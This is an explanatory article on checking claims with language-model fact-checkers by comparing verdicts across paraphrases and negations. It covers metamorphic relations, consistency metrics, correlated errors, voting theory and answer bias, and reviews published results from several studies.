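# Verifying a claim under paraphrases and negations: what consistent verdicts show

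## How a claim is checked through several wordings

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true. Much of it now relies on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. A user gives the model a claim, such as "humans use only 10% of their brains", and asks whether it is true. The answer should depend only on the facts, but it can also depend on the wording, and a model that accepts a claim will sometimes accept its denial too. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), cites a case in which Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" These answers contradict each other, so a reader can tell that one is wrong without knowing which.

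One way to check a claim is to put it to the model in several wordings and compare the answers. This needs no answer key, so it is useful for claims that nobody has checked yet. How strongly agreement between the answers suggests that they are true depends partly on how carefully the check is built.

### The verifier and its verdicts

The verifier is the language model that judges the claim, and the verdict is its answer. Some verifiers work from memory. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which compared models across languages, used a short prompt that asks for "true", "false" or, if the model can reach neither, "no verdict".

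Other verifiers receive evidence along with the claim, such as search results or encyclopedia passages. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, supply entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Thomas Mann, award winner, Nobel Prize in Literature). They ask for a yes or a no, while many other evidence-based verifiers choose among "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

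### An idea from software testing

Software testers were checking answers against each other before language models existed. They call any source of correct answers a "test oracle", and many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed comparing a program's answers to related inputs instead. Its clearest example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. In the paper's worked case, a program with an error in one line returns a distance of 34. That number looks plausible, but the tester can expose the fault by running the reversed query and queries for two stretches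 of the route.

A metamorphic relation is a required relationship between a system's outputs for related inputs. A verifier should give a paraphrase of a claim the same verdict as the claim, and a negation of the claim the opposite verdict. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, built their method MetaQA on these two relations.

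The limits of metamorphic testing also apply to checking claims. According to *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023), a violated relation makes a fault highly probable, but a program with no violations may still have faults. A violation can also mislead, because the relation may not hold for that input. With claims, this happens when a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning.

### One check from start to finish

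The first step is to write variants of the claim. A language model usually generates them from a second prompt, though a person or a template can also produce them. For the claim about the brain, the variants might be two paraphrases, a negation and a question with the opposite framing ("is it false that" instead of "is it true that").

The verifier then checks each version in a separate conversation. If all the questions were in one conversation, the model could simply keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. Yang and colleagues verify each variant independently for this reason.

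The answers now need converting to a single scale, the truth of the original claim. A "no" to the negation counts as a "yes" to the claim, and a "yes" to "is it false that" counts as a "no". Suppose the verifier answers as follows:

| Version | Question | Answer | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is it true that humans use only 10% of their brains? | Yes | True |
| Paraphrase | Is it true that people make use of just a tenth of their brains? | Yes | True |
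| Paraphrase | Is it true that the share of the brain that humans use is only 10%? | No | False |
| Negation | Is this true: it is not the case that humans use only 10% of their brains? | Yes | False |
| Opposite framing | Is it false that humans use only 10% of their brains? | Yes | False |

Before conversion the answers look close to unanimous, with four yeses and one no. After it they split three to two against the claim.

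The next step is to choose an aggregation rule, which is any rule that turns the answers into one verdict or score. A majority vote here returns "false", which is correct, since people use virtually all of their brains. A more cautious system would treat a three-to-two split as a warning and abstain, either withholding the verdict or passing the claim to a person or a more resource-intensive check.

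In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model answered that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, and it mostly gave the same figure when the question was repeated. But when it had to judge variants of that answer one by one, it rejected paraphrases and accepted most of the negations. Rewording the answer revealed an inconsistency that repeating the question had not.

### What makes a variant valid

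A paraphrase is valid if it is true in exactly the circumstances in which the claim is true. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tests this by checking whether the restated claim answers the same yes/no question as the original. It used a language model to apply the test to restatements of 191,817 claims. The pass rate was 97.2% for restatements that added an appeal to authority, 94.4% for those with emotional language, and only 80.8% for those that appealed to consensus. The rate for consensus is probably lower because such an appeal can easily turn a claim about the world into a claim about what people believe.

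One of the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues give reads "the common estimate suggests that humans make use of around 10% of their brains". This is arguably true as a report of popular belief, so a verifier could accept it and reject the original claim without contradicting itself.

Softening a claim can also change its meaning. "Humans may use only 10% of their brains" is a weaker claim than "humans use only 10% of their brains." *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) includes an instruction to rewrite claims in a more cautious tone. The study had human annotators judge whether each rewrite kept the factual meaning and advised them, when in doubt, to imagine checking both versions against a table or a figure.

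Negations go wrong more easily. "Humans do not use 10% of their brains" drops the word "only" and can mean that a tenth lies idle. The MetaQA prompt requires a negation that "should directly contradict the original sentence" and warns against double negatives, but the model still produced "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", which restates the original claim. The verifier correctly rejected that sentence, but the conversion step treated it as a negation, so the rejection counted in favour of the myth.

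The grammar of a question can also suggest an answer. In English, "Is it not probable that…?" sounds as if the speaker expects a yes. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, therefore pair "Is it true that" with "Is it false that" to keep the two sides symmetrical. They also compared ways of writing the same negation, such as "incorrect" and "not correct", and found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points on questions with identical meaning. Disagreement across a single pair of questions may therefore come from the wording of the negation, whatever the claim is about.

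### Negations and contraries

A claim and its negation are contradictories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines as propositions that cannot both be true and cannot both be false. Contraries cannot both be true either, but they can both be false. The encyclopedia's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither.

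Tests of language models often use contraries as negations because swapping one name for another is easy to automate. Ghosh and colleagues start from the fact that Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam and replace Hanoi with Sorkh Qaleh, a place in Iran. The new statement is false, so a sound verifier should answer yes to the original and no to the altered version. They argue that the notion of consistency does not depend on how one computes the negation. This holds only because they start with a statement they know is true and choose a replacement they know makes it false.

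Negating a claim by swapping in another city can fail when the original claim is false. "Da Nang is the capital of Vietnam" and "Hue is the capital of Vietnam" are both false, so a perfect verifier rejects both, but the check expects opposite verdicts and wrongly records a contradiction. A fact-checker does not know beforehand whether a claim is true, so the safer negation is "It is not the case that Da Nang is the capital of Vietnam", which works either way.

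Swapping one term for another negates a claim when exactly two options exist. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) uses "is blue" as the complement of "is red" in controlled tests where those are the only two colors, and a separate control uses the explicit negation "is not red". If other colors were possible, an object that is not red could be green, so "is blue" would not be the negation of "is red".

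Claims about quantities and compound claims can also have apparent negations that are only contraries. "Humans use more than 10% of their brains", another of the MetaQA negations, is strictly a contrary of "humans use about 10%", since both would be false if the figure were 3%. This does little harm, because nobody proposes 3%. The problem is more serious for compound claims. Under the instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a verifier may return "supported" only if the evidence establishes the whole claim, and must return "refuted" if the evidence contradicts any material part. It must therefore refute both "Hanoi is the capital and the largest city of Vietnam", because Ho Chi Minh City is larger, and "Hanoi is neither the capital nor the largest city", because Hanoi is the capital. The proper negation denies only that both parts hold.

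### Converting three-way verdicts

When "not enough information" is among the options, conversion needs one more rule, which Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) present as a short table in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*. Negating a claim swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged, because evidence that does not settle whether the claim is true cannot settle whether it is false.

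The rule breaks down when a system treats "not supported" as "false". Suppose there is no evidence for or against a claim. The system finds no support for the claim and records "false". It then finds no support for the negation, records "false" again, and converts this to "true" for the claim. The two verdicts conflict even though the evidence is the same and the verifier made no logical error. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) prevents this by reserving "refuted" for claims that the evidence positively contradicts. Without this restriction, a naive judge counts unsupported claims as refuted and inflates the number of false claims.

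A second weakness of "unknown" is that a model may give this answer even when the premises settle the question. Huang and colleagues separate these cases from those where the premises leave the question open. In their tests on 204 logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "unknown" on 72.6% of the problems that had a definite answer, under a strict prompt that allowed no written reasoning. A verifier that answered "unknown" to everything would always satisfy the conversion rule but would be useless.

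A single answer can also be inconsistent. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists a claim containing a negation for which the model's reasoning ended in "refuted" but the verdict field read "supported".

### Measuring consistency

If ten claims are each paraphrased once and two of the paraphrases get a different verdict from the original, the flip rate is 20%. Some studies count only the claims that the verifier first judged correctly. If there are eight of those and one verdict changes, the rate is 12.5%. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* counts changes in either direction, so a wrong verdict that becomes right is also a flip. It derives each verdict from a probability with a cutoff of 0.5, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip but a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

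Negation consistency is the share of claim and negation pairs that receive opposite verdicts. If seven of the ten pairs do, it is 70%. Negation consistency and the paraphrase flip rate detect different faults. A verifier that accepts every claim, the extreme case of answer bias, has a seemingly perfect flip rate of zero on paraphrases but a negation consistency of zero.

Family consistency is the share of claims for which the verdicts on all versions are compatible. In the running example of ten claims, two fail on the paraphrase and three on the negation. Family consistency is 50% if these are five different claims, and 70% if the two that fail on the paraphrase also fail on the negation. Adding versions can lower the figure but never raise it, so results from families of different sizes are not directly comparable.

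In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) use the same name for a stricter measure. Each family contains a base question and four reformulations, and it passes only if all five answers are correct. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. A model that gave the same wrong verdict in all five wordings would fail this test but pass the looser one, which only requires the verdicts to agree. Someone who doesn't have the right answers can use only the looser test.

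### When both verdicts are wrong

For a claim and its negation, with true and false as the only verdicts, four outcomes are possible. The claim about the brain is false, so they look like this:

| Verdict on the claim | Verdict on the negation | Correct verdicts | Opposite verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Both | Yes |
| True | True | Negation only | No |
| False | False | Claim only | No |
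| True | False | Neither | Yes |

The check catches the two middle rows. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 7B accepted both a true statement about a Golden Globe award and a false version naming a different film. The check misses the last row. A verifier that has learned the myth about the brain will accept the claim and reject its negation, so its verdicts will be as consistent as those of a verifier that gets the claim right. A wrong verdict repeated across all variants is called a consistent error.

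Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it is easier to verify whether a consistent model's answers are right. The outcomes above support that only in part, because equally consistent verifiers can differ in accuracy. Suppose two verifiers each judge 100 pairs of a claim and its negation. The first gets both verdicts right on 80 pairs and one right on the other 20. The second gets both right on 50, one right on 20 and both wrong on 30. Each has a negation consistency of 80%, but the first has answered 90% of its 200 questions correctly and the second 60%.

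## What logic and probability say about agreement

A verifier can be wrong about both a claim and its negation without contradicting itself, so inconsistency reveals only some of its errors. A short calculation shows how many it reveals and when another wording can reveal more.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a verifier must answer true or false to each claim in a set and to its negation. Let I be the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts, and W the share in which both verdicts are wrong. An inconsistent pair contains exactly one error and a pair in W contains two, so the accuracy over all the answers is

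accuracy = 1 − W − I/2

Both verifiers in the earlier example of 100 pairs had I = 20%, but W was 0 for the first and 30% for the second. A user without an answer key can observe I but not W. Inconsistency of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 10%, but W could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, so accuracy could be anywhere from 90% down to 10%.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived the same relationship for any two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The rate at which the classifiers agree equals 1, minus each one's error rate, plus twice the rate at which both err on the same input. After conversion, the answers to a claim and its negation are two answers to the same question, so rearranging this equation gives the identity above. The identity also holds for a claim and a paraphrase, and it needs no assumption about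 why errors occur.

The guarantee covers the average of the two wordings, which may not be what the user cares about. With I = 20% and W = 0, the verdicts on the original claims could all be right, with every error on a negation, as would happen if the verifier handled "not" badly. The original verdicts could instead be wrong on 20% of claims.

In a larger family, the minimum number of errors equals the number of verdicts in the minority. The five versions of the claim about the brain split three to two after conversion, so at least two answers were wrong, whether or not the claim is true. If all five verdicts had agreed, the minimum would have been zero.

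A later paper with the same main title, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), starts from two intuitions: classifiers that agree are more likely to be correct, and if classifiers break a logical constraint, at least one of them is wrong. The second is always true. How much agreement raises the chance of being correct depends on how often the classifiers are wrong together.

### How much a second answer adds

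Take two answers, each right with probability a, and let r be their error correlation. It is 0 when an error on one wording carries no information about the other, and 1 when the errors always coincide. Both answers are right with probability a² + r·a(1−a), and both are wrong with probability (1−a)² + r·a(1−a). Positive correlation makes both kinds of agreement more common by the same amount. Among pairs that agree, the share that is right is

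[a² + r·a(1−a)] / [a² + (1−a)² + 2r·a(1−a)]

For answers that are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement rate | Accuracy when the answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

As the correlation r rises, the answers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. At r = 1 the second question adds no information. A system that abstains whenever the two answers differ withholds 32% of its verdicts at r = 0 and cuts the error rate on the rest from 20% to 6%. At r = 0.5 it withholds 16%, and the error rate falls only to 14%.

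Platanios, Blum and Mitchell proved that accuracy can be inferred exactly from agreement rates for three or more classifiers whose errors are independent and that each do better than chance. If all the classifiers are equally accurate, an agreement rate of A implies an accuracy of (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. For example, independent classifiers that are each 80% accurate agree 68% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 80%. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5 instead, they agree 84% of the time and the formula gives 91%. At r = 1 they always agree and the formula gives 100%, although their accuracy is still 80%.

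Without independence, the agreement rates are not enough to determine the error rates. Three classifiers supply four equations, one for each pair and one for all three together, but there are seven unknown rates of individual and joint error. The paper's method selects the solution in which errors are as independent as possible, and its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true values on two real data sets. In one of the paper's examples, the classifiers use different information, with one looking at the spelling of a phrase and another at the words around it. Rewordings given to a single verifier lack this separation. Better-than-chance accuracy must also be assumed or established separately, because reversing every verdict leaves all the agreement rates unchanged.

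### Voting over many wordings

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 is a classical basis for the hope that testing a claim in more wordings brings more certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if voters judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a majority becomes more reliable as the odd number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three voters, 94% with five and 99% with eleven.

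Under the same assumptions, the probability that the majority is right depends only on the margin of the vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is the chance that a voter is right, q is 1 − p and d is the margin. Two answers that agree have a margin of two, which gives the 94% in the table when p is 0.8. A three-to-two vote has a margin of one, which gives 80%, the same as a single answer. By this measure, the user who asked about the brain in five ways and got a three-to-two split was no better informed than if they had asked once.

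The weak point in treating agreement as evidence is the assumption that the verdicts are independent. Putting each variant to the verifier in a separate conversation keeps one answer from influencing another, as a secret ballot does with votes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that such votes are statistically independent, because common causes also lead voters to err together. Among human voters, these causes include shared evidence and a shared language. Verdicts on rewordings of one claim also have common causes, including the verifier's training and any passages it receives with every version.

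Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, modeled jurors whose votes depend on the facts only through a shared body of evidence. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret that evidence as an ideal observer would. But evidence can mislead even an ideal observer, as in the paper's example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth, which is usually below 100%.

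Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence is misleading for 10% of claims, and that on each wording the verifier has a 90% chance of reading the evidence as the ideal observer would. A single answer is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), since a misreading of misleading evidence gives the right verdict. As rewordings are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 90%, but the gain comes entirely from claims with good evidence. On claims with misleading evidence, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong, whereas a single answer has a 10% chance of being right. Even when ten rewordings all get the same verdict, it is right only 90% of the time, while the formula for independent votes would put that figure above 99.99%.

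Searching for new evidence with each wording could raise this ceiling if the searches found different sources, but not if they returned copies of the same mistaken article.

### Counting effective votes

A standard formula from survey sampling converts n correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula compares answers by how much their average varies by chance. Correlation inflates the variance of that average by the factor in the denominator, so the average of n correlated answers is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent ones. Ten rewordings at r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent answers, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2, because the total can never exceed 1/r. Repeating a question unchanged has the same problem, because a model makes the same systematic mistakes whatever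 the random seed, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, notes. It calculates that eight attempts at r = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

Different models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a verifier does with evidence. Their average error correlation was 0.39 across 1,000 items, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent votes. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the overall shortfall in accuracy.

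More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether two prompts to a single model share more errors than two different models do. They gave five smaller models the same comparisons in two formats, a direct choice and a rating of each response. On one data set, the error correlation between a model's two formats was 0.08 lower than the correlation between different models, and on another it was 0.19 higher. Changing the format alters a prompt more than paraphrasing does, so these figures cannot be used for r in a check that rewords claims. For such a check,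 r has to be measured on the variants in use.

Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of votes also does not determine how accurate a majority will be. The verifier with misleading evidence on 10% of claims has an accuracy of 82% per answer and an error correlation of 0.39. A verifier that knows the answer to 64% of claims and guesses at random on every wording of the other 36% has the same accuracy and error correlation. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which uses only accuracy and effective votes, predicts that a majority over very many wordings would be right 91% of the time for both. The true figure is 90% for the verifier with misleading evidence but 82% for the one that guesses, because a majority of random guesses is right only half the time.

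For a system that can abstain, the ranking reverses. The guesses produce close votes, so the system can abstain on those claims and keep only the claims that the verifier judges reliably. The misleading evidence produces lopsided votes for the wrong verdict, and no threshold on agreement separates them from lopsided votes for the right one. The value of a check therefore depends less on the amount of correlation than on whether the shared errors come with visible disagreement.

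Shared errors also mean that asking about 100 claims in ten wordings each produces 1,000 answers but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons, each with votes from ten judges, and tested whether one set of responses was significantly better than the other. In one category, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when they treated each comparison as one observation.

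Taking a majority vote can also reduce accuracy when a verifier handles some wordings better than others. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are equally able, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in ability the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. Suppose a verifier is right 90% of the time on a plainly worded claim but only 60% of the time on each of two awkward negations. Even if its errors are independent, a majority of the three verdicts is right only 79% of the time, so the user would do better to ignore the negations.

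People also give partly new information when asked the same question again. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people for numerical guesses, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked for a second guess without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either alone. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of another person's guess, and a second guess three weeks later gave about a third. The delay probably helped because people were less anchored to their first answer. A language model in a new conversation has no first answer to remember, but it still has the same training, so only part of the human result carries over.

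### Belief, answer bias and noise

The calculations so far treat all errors alike. If the verifier reports probabilities, we can separate errors that rewording can remove from those it cannot. A convenient scale for this is log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of "yes". It is 0 at 50%, +1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%.

A simple model treats the log-odds of "yes" as a sum:

claim: belief + answer bias + noise

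negation: −belief + answer bias + noise

Belief here means only the part of the answer that reverses when the claim is negated. The answer bias is a tendency towards "yes" or "no" that stays the same when the claim is negated, and the noise is the part that varies with the wording.

Averaging verdicts over paraphrases reduces noise. If the noise is independent, averaging over four paraphrases halves its typical size. If it is correlated, the paraphrases count as fewer effective votes, and the noise shrinks less. But the underlying belief and any bias toward one answer stay the same across paraphrases, so adding more paraphrases cannot separate them.

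Comparing a claim with its negation helps separate a verifier's belief from its answer bias. Subtracting the negation's log-odds from the claim's cancels the bias, and half the difference is the belief plus some remaining noise. Half the sum estimates the bias. Suppose a verifier with no noise gives 80% to a claim and 50% to its negation. The odds of "yes" are 4:1 for the claim and 1:1 for the negation. Half the difference in log-odds is 0.69, which corresponds to odds of 2:1, or a probability of 0.667. The bias is also 0.69, so it doubles the odds of "yes" from 2:1 to 4:1 for the claim and from 1:2 to 1:1 for the negation.

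Survey researchers used this cancellation long before language models existed. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, so questionnaires often include reverse-worded items, such as "I do not like my job" alongside "I like my job". A respondent who feels neutral but tends to agree might answer 4 on a five-point scale to both. Reversing the second answer turns it into a 2, so the average is 3, the neutral point.

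Removing answer bias does not correct a false belief. Suppose a verifier has learned the myth about the brain with a belief of +2 and has an answer bias of +1, both in log-odds. It gives 95% to the claim and 27% to the negation. Half the difference in log-odds recovers the belief of +2, so the corrected probability for the myth is 88% and the verdict is still wrong.

In this model, a verifier that must answer yes or no says yes whenever the log-odds are above zero. Without noise, it contradicts itself exactly when its answer bias is stronger than its belief, so a negation check flags claims on which the verifier has only a weak opinion. Firmly held beliefs pass the check whether they are true or false. Lowering the answer bias reduces contradictions but doesn't correct the false beliefs.

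The cancellation requires the same bias on both sides, but the negation may use a construction that the verifier tends to reject. If the bias is +1 on the claim and 0 on the negation, half the difference still includes a bias of +0.5, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 62%. A bias measured with one wording of a negation may therefore not apply to another.

The second assumption is that the two statements are exact negations of each other. "Da Nang is the capital of Vietnam" and "Hue is the capital of Vietnam" are contraries, so both can be false, and a good verifier might give each a probability of 5%. The two log-odds are then equal, so half their difference is zero, and the combined probability for Da Nang rises from 5% to 50%. The method treats two correct rejections as a strong tendency to say no.

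### Inconsistent probabilities as prices

The same half-difference appears in an argument about betting. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat a model's probabilities for future events as prices in a market. If the prices for an event and its negation do not add up to 1, a trader can profit whether or not the event happens, which economists call arbitrage.

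Write F(P) for the probability of a claim and F(¬P) for the probability of its negation. The trader moves the price of the claim to p and the price of its negation to 1 − p. In this type of market, the trader earns the logarithm of the new price of the outcome that occurs minus the logarithm of its old price. The total over both questions is:

if the claim is true: 2 ln p − ln F(P) − ln(1 − F(¬P))

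if the claim is false: 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − F(P)) − ln F(¬P)

Raising p improves one line and worsens the other, so the largest guaranteed profit comes where they are equal. Solving for p gives

ln(p/(1−p)) = ½ [ln(F(P)/(1 − F(P))) − ln(F(¬P)/(1 − F(¬P)))]

This is half the difference between the two log-odds, which is also the formula that removes answer bias. For several paraphrases, Paleka and colleagues find that the corresponding price is the average of the log-odds. Reasoning about a trader's profit and modeling how answers arise both lead to the same way of combining the answers.

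The guaranteed profit serves as a measure of how badly the two probabilities conflict:

V = −2 ln[√(F(P)(1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(¬P))]

The violation V is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1 and rises as their sum moves away from 1. For F(P) = 0.8 and F(¬P) = 0.5, the combined price is 0.667 and V is about 0.105. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as failing when V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the violation for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The violation in this example is about ten times that threshold.

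V also penalizes the same gap more when the probabilities are extreme. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1, and 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9. Both sums miss 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. In the second pair, the negation's 0.01 implies a probability of 99% for the claim, while the direct answer was 89%. Those are odds of 99 to 1 and about 8 to 1.

The guarantee of a profit, like the count of contradictions, applies to the two questions together. If the claim in the example is true, moving its price from 0.8 to 0.667 loses money on the claim. The trader more than makes up for this on the negation, where the implied probability of the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.667. Under this scoring rule, combining the answers therefore always improves the total score for the pair, but it can make the probability for the original claim worse.

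### Why coherence is not enough

A verifier that is right about every claim and every negation must be consistent, because true statements cannot contradict each other. But a consistent verifier is not necessarily right. For example, a verifier that answers 50% to every question gives a claim and its paraphrase the same probability, and its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. It passes both tests, yet its answers do not distinguish true claims from false ones.

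Paleka and colleagues mention this case and expect that many different checks would be harder to satisfy without a consistent picture of the world. Their ten checks support this only in part, because a verifier that always answers 50% satisfies seven of them. One check it fails is the rule that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both P and Q. The product is 25%, but the verifier answers 50%. Paraphrases and negations alone are among the easier tests to pass without knowledge.

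The problem matters in practice when researchers use consistency as a training goal. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched a model's internal activity for a pattern that indicates whether a statement is true. They had no answer key, so they looked for a pattern whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Giving every statement a probability of 50% satisfies that condition, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards confident answers.

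Requiring confidence rules out a probe that always answers 50%, but not every other shortcut. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that a probe can also meet the consistency condition by detecting only whether a prompt is in the positive or negative form. Burns and colleagues remove that difference before the search, but the most prominent remaining pattern may still not be knowledge.

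A verifier could use the shortcut of accepting every sentence without the word "not" and rejecting every sentence with it. If all the original claims are affirmative, it gives each claim and its negation opposite verdicts with full confidence, but its accuracy is only the share of claims that are true. Double negatives would reveal this shortcut, because the verifier would reject them while accepting the original claims, when both should get the same verdict. Each further kind of variant can rule out another shortcut.

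Logical checks compare a verifier's answers only with each other, so they cannot rule out a coherent set of false beliefs. A verifier would pass them all if its answers consistently described a fictional world in which people use only a tenth of their brains. Estimating W, the share of claims on which both verdicts are wrong, requires claims with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for finding shared mistakes. If both verdicts are wrong on 20 of 200 such claims, W is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points, provided the 200 resemble the claims the verifier will be used on.

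## How often verdicts change with the wording

### Facts with supplied evidence

Ghosh and colleagues knew the right answer to every question in their test, so their results show both how often a verifier contradicted itself and how many errors it made without contradicting itself. They took facts from three knowledge graphs: Freebase, a general database; NELL, which a program compiled by reading web pages; and Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia. Each test set for simple facts pairs 5,000 true facts with 5,000 false ones, which they made by replacing one name in a true fact. The verifier received a list of related facts from the same graph and answered yes or no.

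The experiments used Google's Gemma 2B and the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the results show how contradictions relate to errors. The table gives results before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

| Model | Facts from | Accuracy before | Negation consistency before | Accuracy after | Negation consistency after |
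|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Freebase | 90% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Llama 2 13B | NELL | 88% | 76% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B | Freebase | 87% | 76% | 97% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | NELL | 71% | 44% | 94% | 88% |
| Gemma 2B | Freebase | 82% | 66% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2B | NELL | 81% | 62% | 94% | 89% |

The identity from the previous section, accuracy = 1 − W − I/2, gives W, the share of pairs with two wrong answers, if accuracy covers both members of each pair. Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy for facts and negations together, and their numbers are consistent with this. In all nine combinations of model and knowledge graph, accuracy before fine-tuning is within one percentage point of 1 − I/2, the value the identity gives when no pair has two wrong answers.

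Llama 2 13B gave inconsistent answers on 19% of the Freebase pairs, each made up of a claim and its negation. One answer in each inconsistent pair must be wrong, so these pairs alone bring accuracy down to 90.5%, close to the reported 90%. Llama 2 7B was inconsistent on 56% of the NELL pairs, which brings accuracy down to 72%, close to the reported 71%. Nearly every error was therefore in an inconsistent pair, although this is calculated from the published averages and Ghosh and colleagues do not state it. A negation check would have flagged almost every pair that contained an error, but would not have shown which answer was wrong.

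The set-up helps explain this, because the supplied list normally contains the true fact. To get both answers wrong, a verifier must reject a statement on the list and accept one that is not there, whereas a bias toward one answer is enough to make it accept both or reject both. On NELL, 71% of Llama 2 7B's answers were right, but it gave opposite answers to fewer than half of the pairs, which is less consistent than random guessing. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the list for Freebase facts, the same model gave the same answer to both statements in 97% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 51%.

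Fine-tuning used 4,000 examples from Freebase, consisting of true facts, false facts, and compound statements with "and" or "or". It rewarded correct answers rather than agreement between answers. Consistency on simple facts rose because fewer pairs contained an error. The gains extended to NELL, which was not in the training data, but were less regular for statements with "or". On Freebase statements with "or", Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 78% to 81% while its consistency fell from 83% to 77%. Long fine-tuning also lowered scores on two general benchmarks.

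Plain instructions did not reliably help the small models. When told to answer yes if the fact was on the list and no otherwise, Llama 2 13B became slightly less consistent on all three graphs, and Llama 2 7B fell from 44% to 23% on NELL. Gemma 2B improved on Freebase but got worse on Wikidata. Larger models benefited. On Freebase, instructions raised negation consistency from 53% to 99% for Llama 2 70B and from 91% to 98% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problem therefore seems specific to small, older models.

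GPT-4o also made more errors that a negation check would miss. Before the added instruction, its accuracy and consistency were both 91%. By the same calculation, contradictions account for only half of its 9% error rate, and pairs with both answers wrong account for the rest.

The check would have missed far more on claims in ordinary English. Ghosh and colleagues took 800 claims from FEVER, a collection of claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and wrote a negation of each by hand. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 2B was 95% consistent under negation but only 73% accurate. It therefore misjudged both the claim and its negation in about 24% of pairs, and contradictions accounted for less than a tenth of its errors.

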